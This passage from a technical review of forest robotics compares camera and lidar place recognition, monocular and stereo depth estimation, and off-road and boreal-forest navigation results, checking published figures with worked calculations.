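where the sum runs over all the scans in the batch. The loss approaches zero when the image is far more similar to its own scan than to any other. The method also computes the loss with images and scans swapped.

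Showing the networks many wrong scans at once during training helps. On one KITTI drive, Puligilla and colleagues measured a Recall@1 of 29.5% with a loss that does this and 21.5% with an older loss that used one wrong example per image.

### Why the loss failed in the forest

When Knights and colleagues trained LIP-Loc on WildCross with this loss, the descriptors collapsed, becoming too similar to tell places apart. They attribute this to false negatives, scans that the loss treats as non-matches although they show nearly the same place as the image.

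Suppose a batch has three scans. An image's descriptor has a product of 2 with its own scan, 2 with a scan taken a metre further along the trail, and 0 with a scan from elsewhere. The loss is −ln [e² / (e² + e² + 1)], or about 0.76. To reduce it, the networks have to separate two scans of the same trees. The repair is to leave nearby scans out of the sum:

L_i = −ln [ exp(v_i · w_i) / ( exp(v_i · w_i) + Σ exp(v_i · w_j) ) ],

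where the second sum now includes only samples more than 50 m from sample i. In the example, the loss falls to 0.13 and nothing pushes the two neighbouring scans apart. (The published version has −x ln x in place of −ln x. That would also be zero when the correct scan gets no weight at all, so it is presumably a misprint.)

The repair worked, but the explanation for the collapse is less certain because Knights and colleagues do not report how they filled their batches. If they sampled each batch of 32 at random from the six training walks, only about three images in ten would have shared a batch with a scan from within 50 m, and most of the scans treated as wrong matches would really have been wrong. If they used neighbouring frames, false negatives would have been far more common.

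Training on city data shows that false negatives do not always cause a collapse. *GeoUniPR* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained a newer cross-modal method on KITTI-360, a set of suburban driving recordings. The method reached a Recall@1 of 95.7% with the ordinary loss and 97.0% when scans within 20 m were excluded.

The exclusion could reduce accuracy in the WildCross test, where a scan 30 m from the query counts as wrong, because the modified loss never trains the model to reject such a scan. The city results suggest that the effect is small. Kim and colleagues required matches to be within 10 m, and excluding scans up to 20 m away worked almost as well as excluding those up to 10 m (97.0% against 97.1%).

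### Half the queries fail

LIP-Loc with the modified loss gave the following results between walks. A match within 25 m counts as correct. The complete table comes from Hall and colleagues.

| Backbone | Venman, Recall@1 (%) | Karawatha, Recall@1 (%) | Average (%) | Correct scan in top five, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 40.2 | 34.3 | 37.2 | 51.7 |
| DINOv2, small, frozen | 52.6 | 45.3 | 48.9 | 60.1 |
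| DINOv3, small, fine-tuned | 56.5 | 48.2 | 52.4 | 60.1 |

Better pretraining appears to help, but the models in the table also differ in other ways. ResNet50 is an older convolutional network, while the two DINO models are vision transformers. Puligilla and colleagues had already found a transformer much better than ResNet50 for this task, so part of the 15-point difference probably comes from the architecture. The effect of moving from DINOv2 to DINOv3 is also unclear, because Knights and colleagues used the best configuration they found for each model, keeping DINOv2 frozen but fine-tuning DINOv3. The two models find a correct scan among the top five equally often, so DINOv3's advantage is limited to ranking.

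Kim and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on city data by using the same transformer size and training method with three generations of DINO. Recall@1 on KITTI-360 rose slightly with each generation, from 97.0% to 97.2% to 97.4%, though there was little room left for improvement.

The frozen DINOv2 result also supports the idea that general features transfer to forests, at least in part. With a frozen backbone, forest training changes only the layer that turns the backbone's output into a descriptor. If both encoders were frozen, a network pretrained on ordinary pictures produced features of lidar images good enough to find the right place for almost half the queries.

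Knights and colleagues seem to have left each query's own walk out of the database, since they call the test one between walks. But they also describe the database as the lidar submaps from "all sequences" in a forest, which taken literally includes that walk. If it was included, every query would have a correct scan recorded at the same moment and facing the same way, and reverse revisits could not explain why half the queries fail.

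### Lidar against lidar on the same walks

Lidar-only retrieval shows whether the geometry of these forests is distinctive enough to identify a place. Knights and colleagues trained three lidar models on WildCross and counted a match as correct only if it was within 3 m. The table gives percentages, and every column except the last is Recall@1.

| Model | Between walks | Within a walk, average | Within V-03 | Within K-03 | Within K-03, correct scan in top five |
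|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinkLoc3Dv2 | 84.6 | 82.0 | 59.3 | 57.8 | 82.7 |
| LoGG3D-Net | 78.2 | 84.0 | 83.2 | 57.3 | 93.7 |
| HOTFormerLoc | 84.9 | 85.6 | 50.9 | 56.5 | 68.6 |

The best lidar models recognise about 85% of places from one walk to another, compared with 62% for the best camera model and 52% for LIP-Loc, even though those two were scored under the much looser 25 m rule. Places in these forests evidently differ enough in shape for a machine to tell most of them apart.

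However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sensor, because a lidar submap covers every direction around the walker, while the camera sees about a quarter of the horizon. A fairer control would repeat the lidar test with each submap cropped to the camera's 95° view, facing the same way. If the score fell to about 60%, the camera's narrow view would explain most of its disadvantage. The lidar models had also trained on walks through the same two forests, as had the fine-tuned camera models.

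K-03 is the main exception, with all three lidar models near 57%. Their top-five scores suggest that they fail there for different reasons. LoGG3D-Net has a correct scan among its first five for 94% of queries, so it usually finds the place but often ranks a wrong scan first. The wrong scan could be just outside the 3 m limit or in another part of the forest. HOTFormerLoc has no correct scan among its first five much more often.

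Reverse revisits are difficult for lidar models too, even though a submap contains the same trees whichever way the walker faces. In the earlier *Wild-Places* tests, Knights and colleagues found that V-03, which has the most reverse revisits, was the hardest walk for every method. K-04, which has hardly any, was the easiest. But a lidar model can handle a change of direction well. LoGG3D-Net scored 83% on V-03, where no camera model exceeded 29%.

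More forest training has so far improved results only modestly on the difficult walks. *Wild-Places* trained its models on parts of walks 01 and 02 and reported a best average Recall@1 of 69.8% within walks 03 and 04, compared with the mid-to-high 90s on city benchmarks. The WildCross splits provide more than twice as many training submaps, and the three newer results average 73 to 74% over the same four walks. The averages in the table are higher largely because they include walks 01 and 02, which are easier for most of the models.

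Lidar also works in forests elsewhere. *Evaluation and Deployment of LiDAR-based Place Recognition in Dense Forests* (Oh, Chebrolu and colleagues, 2024) tested four methods in Finland, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It reports that 80% of proposed loop closures were correct when the two scans were up to 5 m apart, and 60% at up to 10 m.

### Is the difference between sensors the main problem?

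Hall and colleagues predict that significant progress will require methods that explicitly address the difference between image features and 3D structure, and that better backbones or more pretraining on images won't be enough.

Results from cities give this view some support. When Kim and colleagues trained LIP-Loc on KITTI-360, it matched images to images and scans to scans about 98% of the time, but images to scans only 73% of the time. Because matching within each sensor type rarely failed, most of the image-to-scan errors must have come from comparing the two types.

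In forests, by contrast, the best camera-only model finds the right place for only 62% of queries, less than ten points above LIP-Loc. A method that made lidar descriptors as easy to match as image descriptors might gain those few points and still fail on more than a third of queries. It could gain more by using the parts of the lidar map that a forward-facing camera missed. But much of the difficulty seems to come from what a single forest image shows, whether the system compares it with a camera map or a lidar map.

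Two simpler changes also remain untested in the forest. The first is a better descriptor. The DINO versions of LIP-Loc on WildCross use the class token, a single summary of the image, and discard the features of individual patches. Kim and colleagues replaced an average of patch features with SALAD, which groups the features into clusters. This raised Recall@1 from 88.7% to 95.7% on KITTI-360, and from 77.2% to 94.9% on KITTI, which their model had not trained on.

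The second is more varied training data. When Puligilla and colleagues increased the training drives from 5 to 8 and then to 18, Recall@1 on one KITTI drive rose from 28% to 55% and then to 81%. WildCross has far more images than KITTI, but they repeatedly show the same two forests.

### Giving both sensors the same form

Newer methods try to make the two inputs more alike before comparing them. GeoUniPR projects the lidar points into the camera's view, so that each pixel of the lidar image lines up with a pixel of the photograph. It fills the gaps between points and adds two more channels, one for the strength of the returning pulse and one for how flat the surface is around each point.

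The extra channels seem to matter more than the projection. With all three channels, an ordinary range image did as well as the camera-view image on KITTI-360 (97.2% against 97.0%). The camera view helped on the unfamiliar KITTI drives, where it scored 95.9% and the range image 92.5%. With depth alone, the camera view scored only 86.2% on those drives, and adding the flatness channel gave most of the improvement. That channel may be less useful among leaves, which form few flat surfaces.

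GeoUniPR also depends on accurate calibration between the camera and lidar. On one KITTI-360 drive, random rotation errors of up to 5° reduced Recall@1 from 88.4% to 59.2%. Errors of up to 1° lowered it by only about four points.

*SOLVR* (Knights, Barbas Laina and colleagues, 2024) works in the opposite direction and turns camera images into a 3D map. A pretrained network estimates a depth map from each pair of stereo images, and SOLVR uses the camera's path to combine many of these depth maps into one submap. A grid stores the probability that each small volume of space is occupied and updates it with every new depth map, so a false surface that appears in only one of them gradually disappears from the submap. Two other networks produce descriptors of the camera submap and the lidar scan.

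Combining images greatly improved recall. On KITTI drive 00, with a 5 m threshold for correct matches, Recall@1 was 36.1% with a single depth image, 80.2% with simply merged depth maps, and 87.9% with the probabilistic grid. Image sequences also helped camera-only matching on WildCross, although SOLVR gains a wider view of the scene from them as well as more evidence.

SOLVR also estimates the robot's position and orientation relative to the matched scan. On each of three city drives, it was accurate to within 2 m and 5° for at least 93% of all image-scan pairs within 20 m of each other.

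A third method, *CrossPlace*, uses fisheye images, whose wide view could help when a place is revisited from the opposite direction. It converts both sensors' data into images of brightness, depth and object class, using the large version of Depth Anything V2 to estimate depth from the camera images. The outdoor metric version of Depth Anything V2 did badly on WildCross without forest training, so *CrossPlace* would probably need a better depth model in forests.

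### City scores depend on the test

| Test | Correct within | LIP-Loc, Recall@1 (%) | Newer method, Recall@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI-360, Puligilla and colleagues | 20 m | 68.6 | – |
| KITTI-360, Kim and colleagues | 10 m | 73.4 | 97.4 (GeoUniPR) |
| KITTI drive 00, SOLVR test | 20 m | 52.1 | 96.4 (SOLVR) |
| KITTI-360 drive 09, SOLVR test | 20 m | 27.0 | 82.2 (SOLVR) |
| KITTI-360 drive 00, SOLVR test, almost all reverse revisits | 20 m | 11.0 | 76.3 (SOLVR) |
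| WildCross, between walks | 25 m | 52.4 (with DINOv3) | – |

LIP-Loc scored 52% in the forest, well below its 69 to 73% in the first two tests, but both of those tests matched images to scans from the same drive. Kim and colleagues did not count the scan recorded at the same instant as a correct match, but they appear to have counted scans recorded a fraction of a second earlier or later.

In the SOLVR tests, LIP-Loc did no better on city streets than in the forest, and on reverse revisits it did far worse. The forest version had advantages, including a newer backbone and training on other walks past the same trees. Still, these results suggest that forest scenery didn't cause most of LIP-Loc's failures on WildCross. The SOLVR paper attributes the 11% to LIP-Loc encoding only the view ahead. Cropping the lidar panorama makes it resemble the photograph but removes the view a robot would have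 on its way back.

SOLVR's 76% on the same drive suggests that much of this problem is solvable, at least on streets. But SOLVR used the exact camera path supplied with KITTI-360, and a robot would have to estimate its own path.

The published tests of GeoUniPR and SOLVR cover only driving data. GeoUniPR could run on WildCross without its input channel for the strength of the returning lidar pulses, since the submaps there store only the positions of the points. On the KITTI drives, leaving out that channel lowered Recall@1 only from 95.9% to 95.6%. SOLVR needs stereo images, but WildCross uses a single forward-facing camera. A depth model tuned on forest data could replace the stereo pair, but the best one so far has an average error of 16%, or 1.6 m for a trunk 10 m away. Combining many images would reduce random errors, but not errors that persist from one image to the next.

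A lidar map also allows a remedy for reverse revisits that isn't possible with an image database. Each submap covers all directions, so a system could produce several camera-like views of it, including the one facing back along the trail, and store a descriptor for each.

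## Results at other natural sites and on driving robots

Nearly all the forest scores so far come from two eucalypt forests near Brisbane, recorded by people on foot. Tests at other natural sites can show whether depth models misjudge distances there too, and trials on driving robots can show whether the errors matter in practice. The other depth tests lack measured depth across whole images of natural scenes, so their results are narrower than those from WildCross.

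### Distances in front of a camera trap

Ecologists use camera traps to photograph passing animals, and they need the distance to each animal to estimate how many live in an area. *Benchmark on Monocular Metric Depth Estimation in Wildlife Setting* (Niccoli, Seidenari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether depth models can estimate that distance. The researchers took 93 photographs with camera traps at several outdoor sites. In each photograph, a person held a printed calibration pattern at a known distance, mostly between 1 and 5 m and at some sites up to 7 m. They drew a box around the pattern and used the median predicted depth inside it as the model's estimate.

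They compared four released models with a geometric baseline. The baseline assumes that the ground is flat, uses calibration patterns to work out how the ground maps onto the image, and then calculates the distance from the position of the box's bottom edge.

| Method | Mean error (m) | AbsRel | RMSE (m) | Correlation with true distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2, large, indoor version | 0.45 | 0.211 | 0.59 | 0.962 |
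| Geometric baseline | 0.51 | 0.282 | 0.70 | 0.900 |
| Metric3D v2 | 0.87 | 0.285 | 1.00 | 0.974 |
| Depth Pro | 1.13 | 0.336 | 1.39 | 0.931 |
| ZoeDepth | 3.09 | 1.068 | 4.04 | 0.625 |

The failures also occur outside Australia, but not in every model. ZoeDepth's average error is larger than the true distance, while Depth Anything V2 is off by about a fifth. Niccoli and colleagues conclude that methods optimised for urban or indoor scenes may fail in wildlife settings. Their best model's performance complicates that conclusion, because the last stage of its training, which taught it to predict distances in metres, used only computer-generated images of interiors.

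The outdoor version of the same large model had an average error of 148% on WildCross. The indoor version may therefore be the better choice for nearby trunks, but these two results aren't enough to confirm it, because they come from different images and the WildCross error also includes pixels far beyond 7 m.

The correlations show how much of the error is consistent from one photograph to the next. After the best straight-line correction, fitted once to all the photographs, the remaining RMSE is

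(standard deviation of the true distances) × √(1 − r²),

where r is the correlation. If the true distances were spread evenly over 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 m, their standard deviation would be 1.41 m. Metric3D's RMSE would then fall from 1.00 m to about 0.32 m. This supports the idea that pretrained models need only a simple correction, at least for one clear target at close range. It gives no information about shape errors within an image, because the test ignores everything outside the box.

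Niccoli and colleagues recommend the median over the mean, but the mean gave lower average errors for two of the four models. Metric3D's error fell from 0.87 to 0.62 m and Depth Pro's from 1.13 to 0.90 m, although the correlations for both models dropped. One possible reason is that some background pixels inside the box raise the mean, which happens to move the estimate in the right direction when a model places the pattern too close.

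Like a ground robot's view, the test includes outdoor light, vegetation and uneven ground. But its target is a flat, high-contrast pattern held by a person, whose familiar size is a cue to distance. A robot has to judge the distance to trunks of unknown thickness, and it may collide with a branch that covers only a few pixels.

*Depth2Pose* (2026) tests depth models on vegetation without using measured depth. It scores their depth maps by how accurately they help recover the camera's position and orientation. In one version of the test, the first MoGe model scores 66 on images of statues, 53 on vegetation and 57 on average. The metric version of Depth Anything 3 scores 51, 39 and 42, respectively. In another version, both models score higher on vegetation than on average. Vegetation is consistently harder than statues for these models, but not clearly harder than other scenes.

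### Stereo depth on pine branches

*Towards Gold-Standard Depth Estimation for Tree Branches in UAV Forestry* (Lin, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studies depth estimation for drones that would prune radiata pines in New Zealand. Such a drone works 1 to 2 m from a branch and must measure its distance from the branch to within centimetres.

Their drone carried two cameras 63 mm apart. A stereo method finds the same point in both images and measures how far it shifts sideways. If the shift is d pixels, the distance is

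Z = fB / d,

where f is the focal length and B the distance between the cameras. The scale therefore comes from the known camera spacing instead of the size of familiar objects. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a branch 2 m away shifts by 31.5 pixels, and underestimating the shift by one pixel adds about 7 cm to the distance. At 10 m, the shift is only 6.3 pixels, and the same mistake adds 1.9 m. A camera pair suited to pruning would be much less useful to a robot looking along a trail.

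Training still matters because the network has to find matching points among similar twigs. The team compared eight methods, all trained on the computer-generated images of the Scene Flow dataset, without any forest images. The team's 5,313 pairs of branch images have no measured depth, so all the published error figures come from standard indoor, outdoor and driving benchmarks. The evidence on branches is a visual comparison of two methods in three scenes.

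In those scenes, DEFOM-Stereo, which incorporates Depth Anything V2, produced smoother maps with fewer artefacts, while IGEV++ preserved finer branches but was noisier. The team chose DEFOM-Stereo as its reference method, partly because it ranked well across the standard benchmarks. They give its average rank as 1.75, but the ranks they list (fourth, second, first and first) average 2. Smoothness is weak evidence of accuracy, because a method that fills the gap between two twigs would also produce a smooth map.

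This choice affects a later paper, *Training Deep Stereo Matching Networks on Tree Branch Imagery* (2026), which uses DEFOM-Stereo's output to train and score ten other networks. The scores therefore measure agreement with DEFOM-Stereo, and a network that corrected one of DEFOM-Stereo's mistakes would score lower.

Lin, Xue and Zhang (2026), in *Progressive Per-Branch Depth Optimization for DEFOM-Stereo and SAM3 Joint Analysis*, consider current stereo depth maps too noisy for analysing individual branches in complex canopies. Their extra processing reduced the spread of depths within a branch by 82% on average. A smaller spread does not guarantee a smaller error, because the whole branch could be placed 20 cm too far away without increasing the spread.

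*Real-Time Branch-to-Tool Distance Estimation for Autonomous UAV Pruning* (2026) simulates 5,520 stereo pairs of 115 trees to obtain exact depth and complete training labels, even for thin branches. However, simulated depth cannot confirm how accurate a network is on real branches.

### An off-road robot that uses a camera instead of lidar

Marsal and colleagues tested whether imperfect depth maps are good enough for driving. Their off-road navigation system can use either a lidar or a single camera. A lidar typically uses 20 W and a camera 2 W, by their figures, so a robot that doesn't need a lidar saves energy as well as money.

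With the camera, the system uses distances in metres from VINS-Mono to rescale relative depth maps from Depth Anything V2. VINS-Mono estimates these distances by tracking points through the video and combining them with motion-sensor data.

The system then smooths the fitted scale and offset over time. If r(t) is the newly fitted value and s(t) the value the robot uses, then

s(t) = 0.8 s(t − 1) + 0.2 r(t).

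If a tracking error makes the fitted scale jump from 1 to 1.5 for one frame, the robot's value rises only to 1.1. But the value also responds more slowly to real changes, and about a third of the old value remains after five updates.

Blurred edges in the depth map can also create phantom obstacles. The map may contain intermediate depths between a nearby trunk and the distant background, which the system converts into 3D points where nothing exists. To prevent this, the system finds sharp changes in the depth map and discards every pixel within five pixels of them. This opens up the space behind obstacles, but it could also erase thin ones. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stem 5 cm thick appears 10 pixels wide at 5 m, so masking from both edges could remove it completely. At 2 m, it would be 25 pixels wide and its centre would remain.

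Next, the system separates obstacles from the ground. It turns the 3D points upside down and simulates a cloth falling onto them. The cloth approximates the ground, and the system treats anything more than 30 cm above that surface as an obstacle. It keeps track of obstacles after they leave the camera's view and plans a path around them.

The robot needs depths at the right scale because it uses a height threshold to identify obstacles, and scaling every depth scales the estimated heights by the same factor. If every depth is 1.5 times its true value, a harmless 25 cm rock appears 37.5 cm high, and the robot treats it as an obstacle. If every depth is 0.7 times its true value, a 40 cm log appears 28 cm high, and the robot may try to drive over it.

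### Real and simulated trials

The real trials used three layouts with obstacles that the team had placed on off-road terrain. The robot made three runs per layout with each sensor and reached the goal in all nine runs with the camera and all nine with lidar. It took less efficient routes with the camera, turning later and sometimes moving back and forth near an obstacle. The team measured efficiency by dividing the length of a remotely driven reference route by the distance the robot drove. The average was 0.59 with the camera and 0.69 with lidar, a drop of about 15%. (The paper's text gives 22%.)

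Part of the delay came from computation. The robot's computer updated the obstacle map 6 times a second with the camera and 16 times a second with lidar.

Nine successes are too few to establish high reliability. A system that reaches its goal 72% of the time would succeed in all nine runs about one time in 20. The runs also repeated only three layouts, so they provide little evidence about other terrain.

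Each setup had 90 simulated runs, ten for each combination of three environments and three goal distances. The easy environment had red cubes on flat ground, the medium one had trees and rocks, and the hard one added slopes and high grass. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal.

| Distance to goal | Camera | Lidar, same settings | Lidar, settings tuned for each environment |
|---|---|---|---|
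| 10 m | 77% | 70% | 80% |
| 20 m | 97% | 57% | 63% |
| 30 m | 43% | 67% | 73% |
| All 90 runs | 72% | 64% | 72% |

The paper's text gives 93% for the camera and 67% for lidar at 20 m, but the results for the separate environments average to the 97% and 57% shown here.

Marsal and colleagues traced some of the lidar failures to the cloth method, and the goal at 20 m also required several turns. The camera's advantage at that goal therefore does not mean that its depth was more accurate.

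At 30 m, most of the camera's failures occurred in the hard environment, where one run in ten succeeded. High grass caused false obstacles there because its blurred outlines were too wide for the edge filter to remove. But grass cannot explain every failure, because the camera also failed in five of ten runs at this distance in the easy environment, which had no grass.

The simulation also made the vision task easier by supplying the robot's position and exact depths at selected image points. The team used these depths for rescaling because VINS-Mono could not track points reliably in the simulation, where the ground texture repeated and the rendered vegetation left ghost images. These runs therefore test the relative depth maps and the planner, but not the tracking that the real robot depends on.

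Further simulated runs tested the two additions to the depth maps, smoothing and edge masking. Average route efficiency, counting failures as zero, was 0.39 with neither, 0.48 with smoothing, 0.52 with edge masking and 0.58 with both. The effect of each addition is uncertain because differences of about 0.1 may be partly chance. In the hard environment, for example, the full system averaged 0.45 in this comparison but 0.34 in the main results.

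### Why good navigation and poor depth scores can coexist

Hall and colleagues concluded from WildCross that depth estimates from a single camera are not yet reliable enough in forests to replace sensors such as lidar. The robot trials tested something different, so this conclusion does not necessarily contradict their results.

WildCross scores every pixel that has a measured depth, including those showing tree crowns and distant trunks. A ground robot mainly needs to detect nearby objects that block its path. It may drive normally when 40% of the pixels are wrong but all of them show branches high above the trail, and crash when only 1% are wrong but they show a low branch directly ahead.

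The robot also corrects its estimates as it moves. A 20% error is 2 m when a trunk is 10 m away but only 0.4 m when it is 2 m away. A scale error moves each point along the line from the camera, so the trunk's direction remains right and the robot can start steering around it before it knows the exact distance. Scale errors matter more for gaps, because they also change the apparent width. If the depths are 1.5 times too large, a 0.8 m gap looks 1.2 m wide, and a robot 1 m wide may try to pass through it.

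The camera system also used more than a single image. It got scale, which a released depth model often gets wrong in a forest, from tracked points and a motion sensor. *Seeing to Drive on a Single Board* (2026), which describes a small camera-guided rover, also distinguishes relative depth from scale. According to that paper, recent relative depth maps are sharp and stable enough to drive with, but they cannot by themselves give a planner the distance to an object, such as a chair 1.2 m away.

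The rover paper also reports a hardware limit. The large Depth Anything V2 model takes 175 ms per image even on a powerful laptop graphics processor. The rover's developers and the vendor of its low-power chip each converted the small model to the chip's integer arithmetic, and both versions lost large parts of the scene.

*MonoMPC* (2025) uses estimated depth as one input to a collision model rather than treating it as a measurement, on the grounds that depth models alone are inadequate for navigating cluttered, unfamiliar surroundings. The collision model also takes the image and a proposed series of movements, and it predicts a range of possible values for the smallest clearance along the path. The planner can then avoid a path with a high risk of collision even if the depth map is noisy. In real trials, this approach succeeded more often than a standard planner that used the estimated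 depth directly.

Other forest tasks need accurate distances. *DigiForest* (Camurri, Tomelleri and colleagues, 2026) describes legged robots that use lidar to survey a hectare of forest in 20 to 30 minutes and measure trunk diameters to within 2 to 3 cm. A camera-based system would multiply a trunk's width in pixels by its distance and divide by the focal length to get the diameter. A distance error of 16%, the average for the best fine-tuned model on WildCross, would therefore make the estimated diameter of a 30 cm trunk wrong by almost 5 cm.

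The same project also flew a small drone under the canopy without lidar. The drone got depth from a stereo camera, so it did not need a model to estimate scale from a single image.

### Finding the way through a subarctic year

A robot can lose track of where it is even if it avoids every trunk. *FoMo* (Boxan, Jeanson and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for studying this problem in a boreal forest north of Quebec City. The researchers repeatedly drove a half-tonne robot along six routes for a year, covering 64 km. Snow was more than 1 m deep in the open, and roadside snowbanks exceeded 3 m. People steered the robot on most runs, and the researchers later tested how well software could reconstruct its path from the recorded sensor data.

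One test used a map from 29 January and data from other days on the same 1.9 km route. The table shows each method's drift, which is the position error as a percentage of the distance travelled. The wheel-based method is a baseline that uses no map.

| Run | Wheels and motion sensor | Lidar | Radar | Stereo camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 November, fresh snow | 4.6 | 4.8 | 14.2 | 1.5 |
| 10 March, deep snow | 4.6 | 4.3 | 32.3 | 7.6 |
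| 26 June | 3.9 | 11.7 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 24 September | 5.0 | 25.4, incomplete | 9.3 | 2.3 |
| 14 October | 3.7 | 46.5 | 24.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 November, night and rain | 4.6 | 4.3 | 9.3 | Failed |

The stereo camera often had the lowest drift, even when the season had changed. Lidar failed badly on some snow-free days because the January map contained snowbanks that had since melted. On 14 October, it lost track of the robot's position at a sharp turn.

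The low errors do not show that the camera software, ORB-SLAM3, recognised the January forest in October, because it could continue without the January map if it failed to find its position there. It was the only one of the four methods that used loop closure, so it could then correct its drift by recognising places from earlier in the same run. The *FoMo* paper does not establish whether the low errors came from using the January map or from these corrections.

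A later study of the same recordings, *One year in a forest* (Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the old map contributed little. Each test started within 1 m of the map's starting point and kept the same direction of travel. ORB-SLAM3 lost its position within the first 100 m whenever the map came from another day, even in the same season. A second camera method, cuVSLAM, could start only when the map and the test used the same recording.

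Two lidar methods completed most of their runs. One reached 44.5% drift when it used winter data with a summer map, but the other generally stayed close to its usual accuracy across seasons. The large lidar errors in the first test therefore depended partly on the software.

Without an old map or loop closure, the best camera method drifted by 8.7% on average, compared with 3.6% for estimates from the wheels and motion sensor. One lidar method stayed below 1%. Camera and lidar methods both did worse than on standard benchmarks, but the camera methods lost much more accuracy.

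### Snow and false matches

Snow affected the camera methods by hiding detail on the ground. In the example the researchers analysed, 56% of ORB-SLAM3's tracked features were in the lower half of the image in summer, but 1.8% in winter. For cuVSLAM, the share fell from 74.5% to 0.8%.

Features on the ground matter because nearby points shift most in the image as the robot moves. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 2 m to the side and 5 m ahead appears 400 pixels from the image centre, and 444 pixels from it after the robot moves forward 0.5 m. A point equally far to the side but 50 m ahead shifts by only 0.4 pixels. When fresh snow hides the nearby texture, the image contains much less information about how far the robot has travelled.

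Ploughed roads and vehicle tracks restored some of this detail. A rear-facing camera also lost fewer features because the robot's own tracks were in view. This is good evidence that missing information causes some failures, although it comes from estimating movement rather than estimating depth from a single image.

Place recognition was poor in every season. Adding loop closure to one radar method produced 9,860 matches over 48 runs, most of them false, and increased drift by 44 percentage points on average. DROID-SLAM, a camera method, also found mostly false matches, but its network gave each one a confidence weight, and the average drift barely changed. ORB-SLAM3 found only 42 matches in 60 runs, but they were reliable enough that loop closure reduced its drift on all six routes, to an average of about 4.1%.

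Boxan and colleagues attribute the poor recognition to the forest's repetitive appearance. The radar system's place descriptor follows fixed rules instead of learning from images, so a lack of forest training data can't explain its false matches. But the system's unsuitable threshold and coarse, two-dimensional view may have contributed.

Deep snow also caused problems for lidar. In a field trial, the robot tried to repeat a route using a 113-day-old lidar map, but failed where new snowbanks had changed the scene. The team then removed all lidar points less than 2.6 m above the ground, leaving mainly treetops and other tall objects, and the robot could find its position again. This fix requires a lidar with a wide vertical view, and a forward-facing camera may not see enough above the snow.

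Fresh snow could also cause errors in the camera-based navigation system of Marsal and colleagues, which relies on tracked points to set its scale. The snow would leave few of those points on the ground just ahead, where an error in distance or height is most likely to cause a collision.
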